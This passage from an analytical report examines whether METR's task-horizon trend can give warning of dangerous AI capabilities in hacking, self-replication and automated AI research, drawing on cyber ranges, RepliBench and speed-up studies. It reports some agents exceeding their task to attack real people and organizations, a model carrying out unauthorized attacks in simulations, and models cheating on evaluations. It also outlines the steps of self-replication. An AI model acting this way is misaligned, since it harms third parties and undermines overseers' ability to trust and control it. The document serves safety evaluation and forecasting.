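The developer could reduce this problem by fixing the rules before it sees the new results. It could specify how many tasks of each length and topic a replacement set must contain, and keep some old tasks in it to link it to the old set. It could also name the models to use for the conversion and have an outside evaluator calculate it. During the changeover, it could run the newest model on both sets and act on whichever gave the earlier crossing date.

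## Whether the trend holds for hacking and self-replication

Most of METR's tasks are harmless programming jobs, though some are hacking contests. A developer that uses METR's trend to warn of a cyberattack, or of a model surviving without human help, assumes that dangerous abilities improve as fast as harmless ones. Researchers have tested this assumption for hacking by measuring horizons on hacking tasks, but for self-replication they have only success rates on separate skills.

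The software trend could carry over in two ways. If its level transfers, a model that completes twelve-hour programming tasks also completes twelve-hour hacking tasks. If only its slope transfers, hacking horizons are longer or shorter than software horizons but double in the same time. A developer would then have to measure the hacking horizon separately, but could project it forward using the software doubling time.

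### Horizons on hacking tasks

Offensive security means finding weaknesses in computer systems and using them to get in, which professionals do with the owner's permission. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five offensive security benchmarks, with tasks that would take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. Horizons doubled about every five months. But the best models had a 50% horizon of only six minutes, when the best software horizon was nearly two hours.

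The six-minute horizon may be much too low. The human task times were estimates, many of them anchored to reference times, and if those anchors were too short, the horizons were too. Peters later agreed in a discussion that the anchors could explain much of the gap with METR. In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), Peters then asked security professionals for help with better estimates.

Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, studied AI hacking in 2026 using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, horizons on hacking tasks had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours when they could use two million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. With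 more tokens, the estimate rose to 10.5 hours, close to METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on software tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on its own hacking tasks. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the 50% horizon at under ten minutes in early 2023 and over an hour by mid-2025. The doubling time was about eight months, which AISI called an upper bound. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth.

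AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's software results for about the same period and got 4.2 months. The hacking and software horizons themselves were similar for at least one model. AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon for hacking at 16 minutes. METR estimated its 50% horizon for software at about two hours. Since 80% horizons in the 2025 data were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, its 80% software horizon would be 20 to 30 minutes.

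### The effect of the token budget

AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months comes from runs limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps old and new models comparable. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

In the summer of 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that raising the token limit to 50 million lengthened the best model's 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the rate AISI had published in May. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because AISI's longest hacking task in May was 12 hours.

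A larger token budget also makes the trend steeper. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first, and newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones. For models released in the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a doubling time of 4.7 months with the smaller budget would be 2.9 months with the larger one.

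| Study | Success rate | Doubling time | Horizon of the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | about 5 months | 6 minutes |
| AISI, December 2025 | 50% | about 8 months | over an hour |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | 5.7 months since 2024 | about 3 hours, or 10.5 with more tokens |
| AISI, mid-2026 | 80% | 4.7 months, less with more tokens | about 2 hours, or 14 with more tokens |

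These differences move a crossing date by more than a year. If the 80% hacking horizon starts at 2 hours and doubles every 4.7 months, it reaches a working month around the end of 2028. If it starts at 14 hours and doubles every 2.9 months, it reaches that length in spring 2027. An attacker can choose the larger budget, so a developer should plan for the earlier date.

The time horizon for self-contained hacking tasks has grown at roughly the same rate as the horizon for software tasks. AISI's doubling times of 4.7 and 4.2 months are too close to tell apart. Lyptus's 5.7 months is clearly slower than METR's software trend since 2024, in which the horizon doubled every three to three and a half months, but a small token budget may explain much of the difference. The software trend is a less reliable guide to how long the hacking horizon is at any given time. In mid-2025, two estimates of the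 hacking horizon differed at least tenfold, and since then changes in the token budget alone have shifted estimates by a factor of 3.5 to 7.

### Attacks on whole networks

A real attack is usually a long series of steps, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into from start to finish. AISI's December 2025 report described a nine-stage range. Among the first three stages, models were getting better at the easiest but still rarely completed the other two.

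Another range, The Last Ones, simulates a small and weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Projecting from AISI's December figures, a one-hour horizon in mid-2025 that doubles every eight months, would have put a 20-hour horizon in spring 2028. The revised doubling time of 4.7 months would have put it in early 2027. Mythos Preview completed the range in April 2026, and a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts by May. The projections were too late partly because of the token limit used to measure the trend. No model completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, twelve times that limit.

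AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive as writing, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". OpenAI had already judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for hacking, and AISI said its results supported that.

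This change was far more abrupt than a horizon curve would suggest. On a success curve with a slope of 1, a model's chance of completing a task rises from 10% to 90% as its horizon grows 81-fold. That takes more than six doublings, or nearly two years at 3.6 months each. METR's curve is this gradual because it averages over many tasks, most of which a given model either always passes or always fails. On one particular attack, models can go from failing to succeeding in a single release, and the average trend is little help in predicting which one.

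The newer model was also faster and cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. These are the hours the agents ran, so a horizon based on how long tasks take humans does not measure the speedup. Speed matters in an attack because it leaves a security team less time to notice and respond.

### Why real attacks may be harder than the tests

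Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching Zero Energy and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders either, and AISI did not penalize agents for setting off alerts. These results therefore probably overstate what the same models could do against an organization that monitors its network and shuts intruders out. They also leave out the help defenders get from AI, which has already made them better at finding their own weaknesses.

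Active defenders matter most when one mistake ends the attempt. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, reports in its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex that the model did well on single tasks but completed no multi-step scenarios. GPT-5.3-Codex was one of the models with a three-hour horizon in Lyptus's study. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex found that the model showed knowledge of the individual techniques but could not reliably put them in order and adapt when something failed. The Zero Energy results suggest that the newest models have largely overcome this weakness, at least where a mistake does not end the attempt.

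Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which a model declined a task that a version of it adapted for security work carried out. A horizon measured with safeguards on reflects both a model's capabilities and its refusals, and it could jump if someone got around the safeguards. AISI therefore switched them off for Zero Energy. Its results show what the models are capable of, but not what a member of the public could get the released versions to do.

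A closed model's safeguards offer less protection once a similarly capable model is available for download, because users can easily remove the downloaded model's safeguards. According to AISI, recent open models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Safeguards on a closed model therefore delay unrestricted access to its hacking ability by about the time the hacking horizon takes to double, or a little longer.

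The shortage of expert timings limits how precisely anyone can check whether the trend holds for hacking. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and has few human times for the six longest. Lyptus had only ten experts to cover a field with many specialties. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and any cheating it misses would make its horizon estimates too long.

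Developers' training choices can change how good models are at hacking compared with other programming. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on security contests in early 2025 because hacking skills are dangerous, which might explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all of METR's two-to-four-hour tasks. If a developer stops avoiding such training, its models' hacking ability could catch up with their other programming skills within one release. The software trend would give no warning of that change, because it would result from a training decision.

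### Dangers that need only short tasks

Some dangerous work takes little time but needs rare expertise. In an earlier study by the research institute RAND, people using 2025 chatbots almost never solved the harder hacking challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to agents running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. Many more people can therefore do what only specialists could do before, and a threshold of 167 hours would not catch this danger.

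Hours are also a poor measure of skill at finding unknown flaws. In Booz Allen's tests, nearly all models did well at finding a flaw that the testers had planted, but all nine leading models scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of widely used software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on other targets, the model found several unknown flaws in widely used programs and mobile devices, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. A flaw that no person has found has no human baseline. Someone who looked in the right place might find it in an afternoon, while others could search for months without success.

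An agent can also do great harm by repeating a short task many times. An agent that succeeds against only 1% of its targets would still succeed against 100 out of 10,000, and its 50% horizon could be far shorter than the task. A developer worried about either kind of danger has to test for it directly, because agents could become dangerous while METR's trend is still well below the threshold.

### Self-replication

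AISI's RepliBench is a set of 20 evaluations that test simplified versions of the steps self-replication requires, such as passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

AISI found that the strongest models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but still struggled to set up a copy on a new machine and keep access to it. These results are from the third quarter of 2025, when the longest software horizon was a little over two hours, so they probably understate what current models can do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which agents broke into a prepared server and started a working copy of a language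 model there, although the closed models copied an open model's weights instead of their own.

A model that averages a 60% success rate across stages may complete the whole chain much less often. Suppose it passes each of two early stages 90% of the time and each of two late stages 30% of the time. Its average is 60%, but if the stages are independent and it gets one try at each, it completes all four in only 7% of attempts. If its success rate on each late stage rises to 70%, its average rises to 80% and its success rate on the whole chain to 40%. Most of the danger would therefore appear late, when models improve at their weakest stages.

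RepliBench scores rose about as fast as the software trend would suggest. Success rates went from at most 5% to at least 60% in a little over two years, which means the odds of success grew at least 28-fold. On METR's tasks, each doubling of a model's horizon multiplies its odds on a given task by about 1.8, so a 28-fold increase corresponds to nearly six doublings, or about one every five months. But this conversion works only if difficulty rises with the time humans need on RepliBench tasks as it does on METR's, and AISI reports only success rates, not horizons.

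There are good reasons to doubt that the time a task takes a person is a useful measure of difficulty for self-replication. A person can pass an identity check in minutes with a passport and a bank account, but a model has neither, so the check is difficult for it largely regardless of how long the task is. Copying one's own weights has no human equivalent. Keeping a copy running has no endpoint, so the relevant measure is how many days the copy survives rather than how many hours of work it would take a person.

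Neither the level nor the slope of the software trend transfers to self-replication well enough to set a gate. A model with a 40-hour programming horizon might still fail at a five-minute identity check, but a person could quickly remove that obstacle by doing the step for it. Better hacking skills could also let the model get around the check by obtaining computing power another way. A developer would learn more from the success rate at each stage, and from attempts at the complete chain, than from any time horizon.

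### Ability and willingness

All these tests measure whether a model can do a task when asked. As of December 2025, AISI had seen no evidence that models tried to replicate themselves without being told to. It had also searched more than 2,700 records of its tests and found no signs that models were deliberately performing badly.

In July 2026, agents in an AISI hacking test went beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people and organizations. AISI paused its highest-risk tests until it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs as they happened (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

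Two months later, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra was also one of the two models that solved Zero Energy, so in this case willingness and ability increased together. But a model could become more willing to attack without any change in its horizon, and a gate based only on the horizon would not detect the added danger.

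## From task horizon to automated AI research

METR's test tasks resemble AI research more than hacking or self-replication, because many are programming and machine learning tasks. But METR measures the task horizon in hours, while Anthropic's research threshold can depend on the pace of AI progress. To relate the horizon to the threshold, a forecaster has to estimate how much an agent speeds up researchers' work, and then how much that speeds up AI progress.

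### From longer tasks to faster researchers

Suppose AI takes over a share f of a researcher's work and the researcher does the rest at the usual speed. The work then takes 1 − f as long as before, so

speed-up = 1/(1 − f)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Automating half the work doubles a researcher's speed, but a tenfold speed-up requires automating 90% of it.

Handing a task to an AI agent also takes human time, because someone has to write the instructions, check the result and deal with failures. For example, a researcher's 40-hour week might consist of four four-hour tasks, one 16-hour task, and eight hours of deciding what to work on, which the agent cannot do. Instructing the agent and checking its work takes a fifth of the time the task would take by hand. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. A task of t hours on which the agent succeeds with probability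 p then takes, on average, t × (0.2 + (1 − p)) hours of human time.

With a slope of 1, an agent with an 8-hour horizon passes about 67% of the 4-hour tasks and 33% of the 16-hour ones. Doubling its horizon to 16 hours raises those rates to 80% and 50%. The table shows the hours the researcher still has to work.

| Work in the week | By hand | 8-hour horizon | 16-hour horizon | Agent never fails |
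|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to work on | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Four four-hour tasks | 16 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| One 16-hour task | 16 | 13.9 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| Total | 40 | 30.4 | 25.6 | 14.4 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.32 | 1.56 | 2.78 |

Doubling the horizon makes the researcher only 19% faster. Even an agent that never failed would make the researcher only 2.8 times as fast, because deciding, instructing and checking would still take more than 14 hours. Halving the time spent on instructions and checking would raise that limit to 3.6 times.

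The example assumes that a failure takes up no more time than doing the task by hand. METR warns that if an agent needs half as many interventions, its failures will probably be more complex, so each intervention will take longer. Replacing the invented numbers with real ones would require records of how people spend their time with agents, such as screen recordings. METR has begun to study 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

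Agents also change which tasks people do. A researcher might spend ten minutes getting an agent to make charts that would take a day by hand, which looks like an almost fiftyfold speed-up. But if the researcher would never have made those charts without AI, they may add little to the research. METR therefore distinguishes the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the change in the value of the work, and has shown that the three can differ substantially.

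### From faster researchers to faster progress

AI models improve partly because researchers find better algorithms and partly because companies train them with more computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall capability to improve twice as fast. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it comes from AI.

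Finding better algorithms takes computing power as well as labour, because researchers have to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of each. Making progress two to three times as fast without extra computing power then requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast.

Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She roughly estimates that doubling the pace now requires a tenfold speed-up, meaning that each researcher does ten days of work in one day. This is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

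On Cotra's assumptions, but without her adjustment for harder ideas, the researcher in the example would make AI progress 7–10% faster with the 8-hour agent and 13–17% faster with the 16-hour agent. Doubling the horizon thus has only a small effect on the quantity in Anthropic's threshold. But these figures give labour and computing power equal weight, which is a guess. A simpler METR model, which treats AI as extra researchers instead of faster ones, gives labour a weight of only 12–35%. Even at 35%, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would take about seven times as much labour, compared with four times under equal weighting.

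Choosing what to research may be another bottleneck. OpenAI found that high-level planning still made up a very small share of the text its researchers' agents produced in August 2026, although agents were doing more of every kind of research work. It expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to limit further progress.

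### Timeline models with and without the horizon

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when the first "Automated Coder" will appear. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

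AI Futures' original model starts from METR's trend. The forecasters guess what horizon an Automated Coder would have, then use the trend to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) it would need. One parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. According to METR, changing this parameter alone can move the predicted date of the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. AI Futures now acknowledges another weakness, that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would.

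The simpler model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), leaves the horizon out. It has 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures model's 33, and it forecasts the share of AI research that AI can do:

f/(1 − f) = (E/E₅₀)^v

Here E is the effective compute of the best AI, E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and v sets how quickly automation increases as models improve. The left side equals the speed-up from Amdahl's law minus one, and it grows exponentially as long as effective compute does. At the growth rates METR assumed for January 2026, it doubles every 5 to 14 months, depending on v.

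The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. Some assumptions are deliberately cautious, such as that AI never fully automates the work. The date is most sensitive to v and to how quickly better algorithms become harder to find. The parameters are educated guesses, and METR cannot easily test the model on the past because AI automated very little research before 2025.

In mid-2026, AI Futures added two ways of dating the Automated Coder that do not use the horizon. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates the coding speed-up U, which is how many times as fast AI makes software engineers. In its simplest form, the wait is

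T = D × log₂((U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

where U₀ is today's speed-up, U₁ is the speed-up at which an Automated Coder exists, and D is the doubling time of U − 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for today's speed-up, 20 for the Automated Coder and five months for the doubling time, which gives a wait of 21 months, until spring 2028.

The threshold affects the forecast much less here than in the horizon version. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months. The estimate of today's speed-up has a much larger effect. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR trial, while Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 4 in an April survey. With the other estimates unchanged, the wait is 44 months if today's speed-up is 1.04 and 13 months if it is 4.

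The doubling time also rests partly on surveys. Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in April 2026, but the September figure was a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the April figure was a geometric mean. Taken literally, they imply a doubling time of two months. AI Futures lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer model was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

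The three methods gave similar dates, which AI Futures considers somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same people chose the parameters for all three, and one of those people had seen results from the simple speed-up model before choosing his. A reader also objected that making human programmers faster does not show that AI can work without them, because if AI multiplies what people produce, it would produce nothing on its own.

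### Direct measurements

METR has run randomized trials to measure the speed-up, randomly assigning each task to be done with or without access to AI. The first trial used data from February to June 2025 and found that AI made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. The best models at the time had 50% horizons of about one to two hours, so a horizon of that length did not guarantee any speed-up on real work.

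METR began a second trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues judge its results unreliable (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it could not accurately time developers who ran several agents at once.

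A later study design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

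This is the speed-up from replacing one AI with another, so the gain over working without AI could be larger or smaller depending on how much Opus 4.6 helped. Using a fixed task also prevents people from choosing work that suits the AI. But making a script faster is easy to check, and METR had already found that Opus 4.6 was unusually good at such problems. One task of this kind cannot show how much Fable 5 speeds up research as a whole.

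OpenAI measures agents by the kind of work they can do under supervision. In September 2026, it said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

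These figures do not show how much the agents sped up research. Running time does not measure how much useful work the agents did, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. Researchers ran more experiments than ever in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these figures suggest.

METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to measuring the quantity used in the research threshold. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025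 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If AI caused 80% of it, as METR tentatively guesses, AI alone raised the pace by about 70%. The scores cover well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

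*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters a great deal for the forecasts, but outsiders cannot check it because, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

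### How much warning the horizon adds

Forecasts of the 2026 horizon were fairly good, and METR's November result was less than one doubling above Cotra's January forecast. Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research were worse. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If METR's estimates are right, AI added two to five times as much progress as Greenblatt expected. Forecasters could see from the horizon that agents were improving quickly, but they did not know how to estimate the resulting speed-up in research.

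A threshold of 167 hours would have been too high for this danger. When Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its research threshold, METR projected that the best public models were still about seven months from reaching 167 hours. Anthropic's internal models may have had longer horizons, but METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. The pace of progress had roughly doubled well before full automation. In May, METR had criticized Anthropic's risk argument for overlooking the possibility that this could happen.

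Measuring the speed-up directly avoids the conversion but gives little warning. METR's estimate required about a year of new models to compare with the earlier trend. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. About three months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

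A developer can get more notice by projecting the speed-up forward, as AI Futures does, but only once the speed-up is large enough to measure. AI Futures takes a speed-up range of 1.04 to 1.2 from METR's second trial. With a doubling time of five months, the projected date moves by almost a year between the two ends of that range. Before the speed-up was measurable, the horizon was more useful because METR could measure it years before agents made researchers noticeably faster.

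When AI makes research about twice as fast, a developer with good internal records learns more from projecting that speed-up than from projecting the task horizon. Outsiders still need the horizon because they can test a released model without the company's permission but cannot see how fast the company's researchers work.

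## What warning rule the errors allow

A developer can base a gate on an inaccurate horizon if it knows whether each error makes the alarm early or late, and by roughly how many months. At the recent doubling time, each factor of two in the horizon shifts the alarm by 3.6 months, so the developer can compare all the errors in months.

### The errors in months

The table is for a gate that uses METR's central estimate of the best public model's 50% horizon. Alarms are early or late relative to when the developer needs them.

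| Source of error | Factor | Months | Alarm | Could it change the slope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of success curve | 1.5 | 2 | early | slightly |
| Random errors in task lengths | 1.3–1.7 | 1.5–2.7 | early | slightly |
| Mix of tasks in the set | 2 | 3.6 | either | yes |
| Speed of the people timed | 2.3 | 4.3 | either | yes, if stronger people did the harder tasks |
| Danger needs 80% success, not 50% | 10 | 12 | early | no sign on METR's tasks |
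| Danger needs messy real work | 33 | 18 | early | yes, if the gap is growing |
| Danger needs visual computer use | 40–100 | 19–24 | early | no sign so far |
| Token budget too small (hacking) | 3.5–7 | 6.5–10 | late | yes |
| Unreleased models and slow publication | 1.2–2.1 | 1–4 | late | yes, if companies' lead is growing |

METR considers the mix of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its estimates. A consistent error in the speed of the people it timed, which ErnestScribbler examined, could matter slightly more. Together, the errors from the curve, the task mix and the people timed typically shift the projected date by about six months if they are independent, and by ten months if they all go in the same direction.

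The errors of a year or more arise because the danger may require something that METR's tasks do not test, so better measurement on the same tasks will not reduce them. These errors also overlap, because much real work is both messy and done on a screen. A developer should therefore not add the 18 months for one to the 24 months for the other. Naam's factor of 33 is for an 80% success rate. At 50%, OpenAI's data imply a factor of about 17, or 15 months.

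These large errors make the alarm early, but dividing the horizon by them to compensate would have been a mistake for AI research. When Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met its research threshold, the best public models had horizons of about 40 hours. Dividing by seventeen gives a little over two hours, which would have looked far too short for AI to double the pace of a company's progress.

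An error in the slope matters less when the threshold is close. If the doubling time is wrong by 20%, the projected date moves by 0.7 months per doubling, so the slope error takes six doublings to match the error from human speed. A working month is only about two doublings from the November horizon. The easy stretch that Fithian found between two and thirty minutes has little effect on such a short projection if the developer fits its trend only to models that have passed that range.

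### Three rules for the 167-hour gate

The hypothetical gate takes effect when the horizon is projected to reach 167 hours in less than six months. The developer still has to choose which horizon to project from. The table applies three possible rules to the record, using the doubling times METR had published by each date.

| Horizon projected forward | Gate takes effect | Compared with Anthropic's announcement |
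|---|---|---|
| METR's central estimate | December 2026 | 1 month later |
| METR's upper confidence limit | February 2026 | almost 9 months earlier |
| Highest estimate from several suites | April 2026 | 7 months earlier |

No public model has a measured horizon of 167 hours yet, so Anthropic's announcement is the best available test of whether a warning came in time. The company may have crossed its threshold somewhat earlier, because four days before the announcement Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the wording of Anthropic's policy that it already had.

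The central estimate would have missed this event. Based on Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour task horizon, the gate would have been due in mid-November, and METR's newer projection moves it to December. Both dates are too late, mainly because the 167-hour threshold was too high for this danger.

The upper limit for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, only 1.3 doublings below the 167-hour threshold, so that rule would have applied as soon as METR published the estimate. It would not have applied in 2025, when the highest upper limit was 21 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. At the doubling time of the old task set, that limit would have taken another 16 months to reach the threshold.

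Upper limits can also fall when METR adds tasks. A developer with a simple threshold of 16 hours would have crossed it on 19 December 2025, when METR published that 21-hour limit. Six weeks later, METR's larger task set lowered the limit to 12 hours, and in February Opus 4.6 raised it above 16 again. Such a rule has to specify whether an alarm can lapse. It also gives developers a good reason to pay for more tasks, because a narrower interval usually means a later alarm.

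The April date comes from *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which converted a broader measure of Claude Mythos Preview's progress into a horizon of 87 hours. The essay also notes that the model completed two of Anthropic's three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks are very little evidence, and METR's interval for an early version of the model, 8.5 to 55 hours, excludes 87.

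If the rule relies on the earliest date, each suite the developer adds makes a false alarm more likely. With five independent suites, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 41%. Including the method that compares AIs with human success rates would have triggered the gate in December 2025, because it gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 444 billion minutes. Requiring alarms from two suites would have prevented this. However, AISI's hacking tests with the larger token budget would have provided the second alarm in autumn 2026, too close to Anthropic's announcement to give much notice.

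A threshold of 40 hours allows a fairer test, because models have now reached it. In February 2026, a projection from Opus 4.6's central estimate put the crossing in early September, so a gate with six months' notice would have taken effect in early March. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had already tested by September, is one of the models that complete about a working week of human work. The projection was therefore about right. A developer that waited for METR to publish a 40-hour result would have waited until 20 November, ten days after Anthropic's announcement.

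The same calculation was much less certain a month earlier, in January, when it started from Opus 4.5. The trend since 2023 gave a crossing date of December 2026, and the trend since 2024 gave August 2026. A developer that has not fixed the trend period in advance can therefore move its deadline by four months.

### The cost of a false alarm or a miss

If the hypothetical gate stops new training runs because of a false alarm, the developer loses months of progress while its competitors continue. The upper-limit rule would have stopped training ten months before the central rule, and the best horizon doubles almost three times in that period. If the developer misses the danger, it has a model worth stealing, and its security could take years to improve.

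Suppose a false alarm costs F, a miss costs M, and the chance that the model will pass the threshold within six months is p. The expected cost of waiting is pM, and the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F. Acting is therefore better when

p > F/(F + M)

Using the central estimate means acting when p reaches 50%, which makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Using the upper limit of a 95% interval means acting when p reaches 2.5%, which makes sense if a miss is 39 times as bad as a false alarm.

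Few developers would accept either ratio for a halt to training. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act at a 20% probability. If the uncertainty around Opus 4.6's horizon is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there was a 20% chance that the horizon was above 25 hours. A gate based on that figure would have taken effect around July 2026, four months before Anthropic's announcement.

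These percentages are less exact than they look, because METR's interval leaves out errors in the human times and all the larger errors in the first table. METR (2026) published a warning from one of the original paper's main authors that many people overstate the precision of horizon estimates. The formula still helps in choosing a rule. A cheap response, such as an outside assessment, can start once the upper limit reaches the threshold, while an expensive one should wait for a higher probability.

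### Delays and unreleased models

Testing a model takes METR at least one to two weeks. At the recent rate, the best horizon grows by about 9% in two weeks, so this delay alone hardly matters, but the wait for a published result can be much longer. METR publishes a horizon only when the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. It tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. It added no models to its results page between 8 May and early September 2026, and listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a horizon.

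Companies also have internal models that are stronger than their public ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) compares two internal Anthropic models on METR's chart with public models of the same date. The internal models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher on Anthropic's capability index, which was rising by 29 points a year, so they were about three weeks ahead. But dprkay assumes that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model, so the comparison does not show how long Anthropic uses an entirely new model before releasing it.

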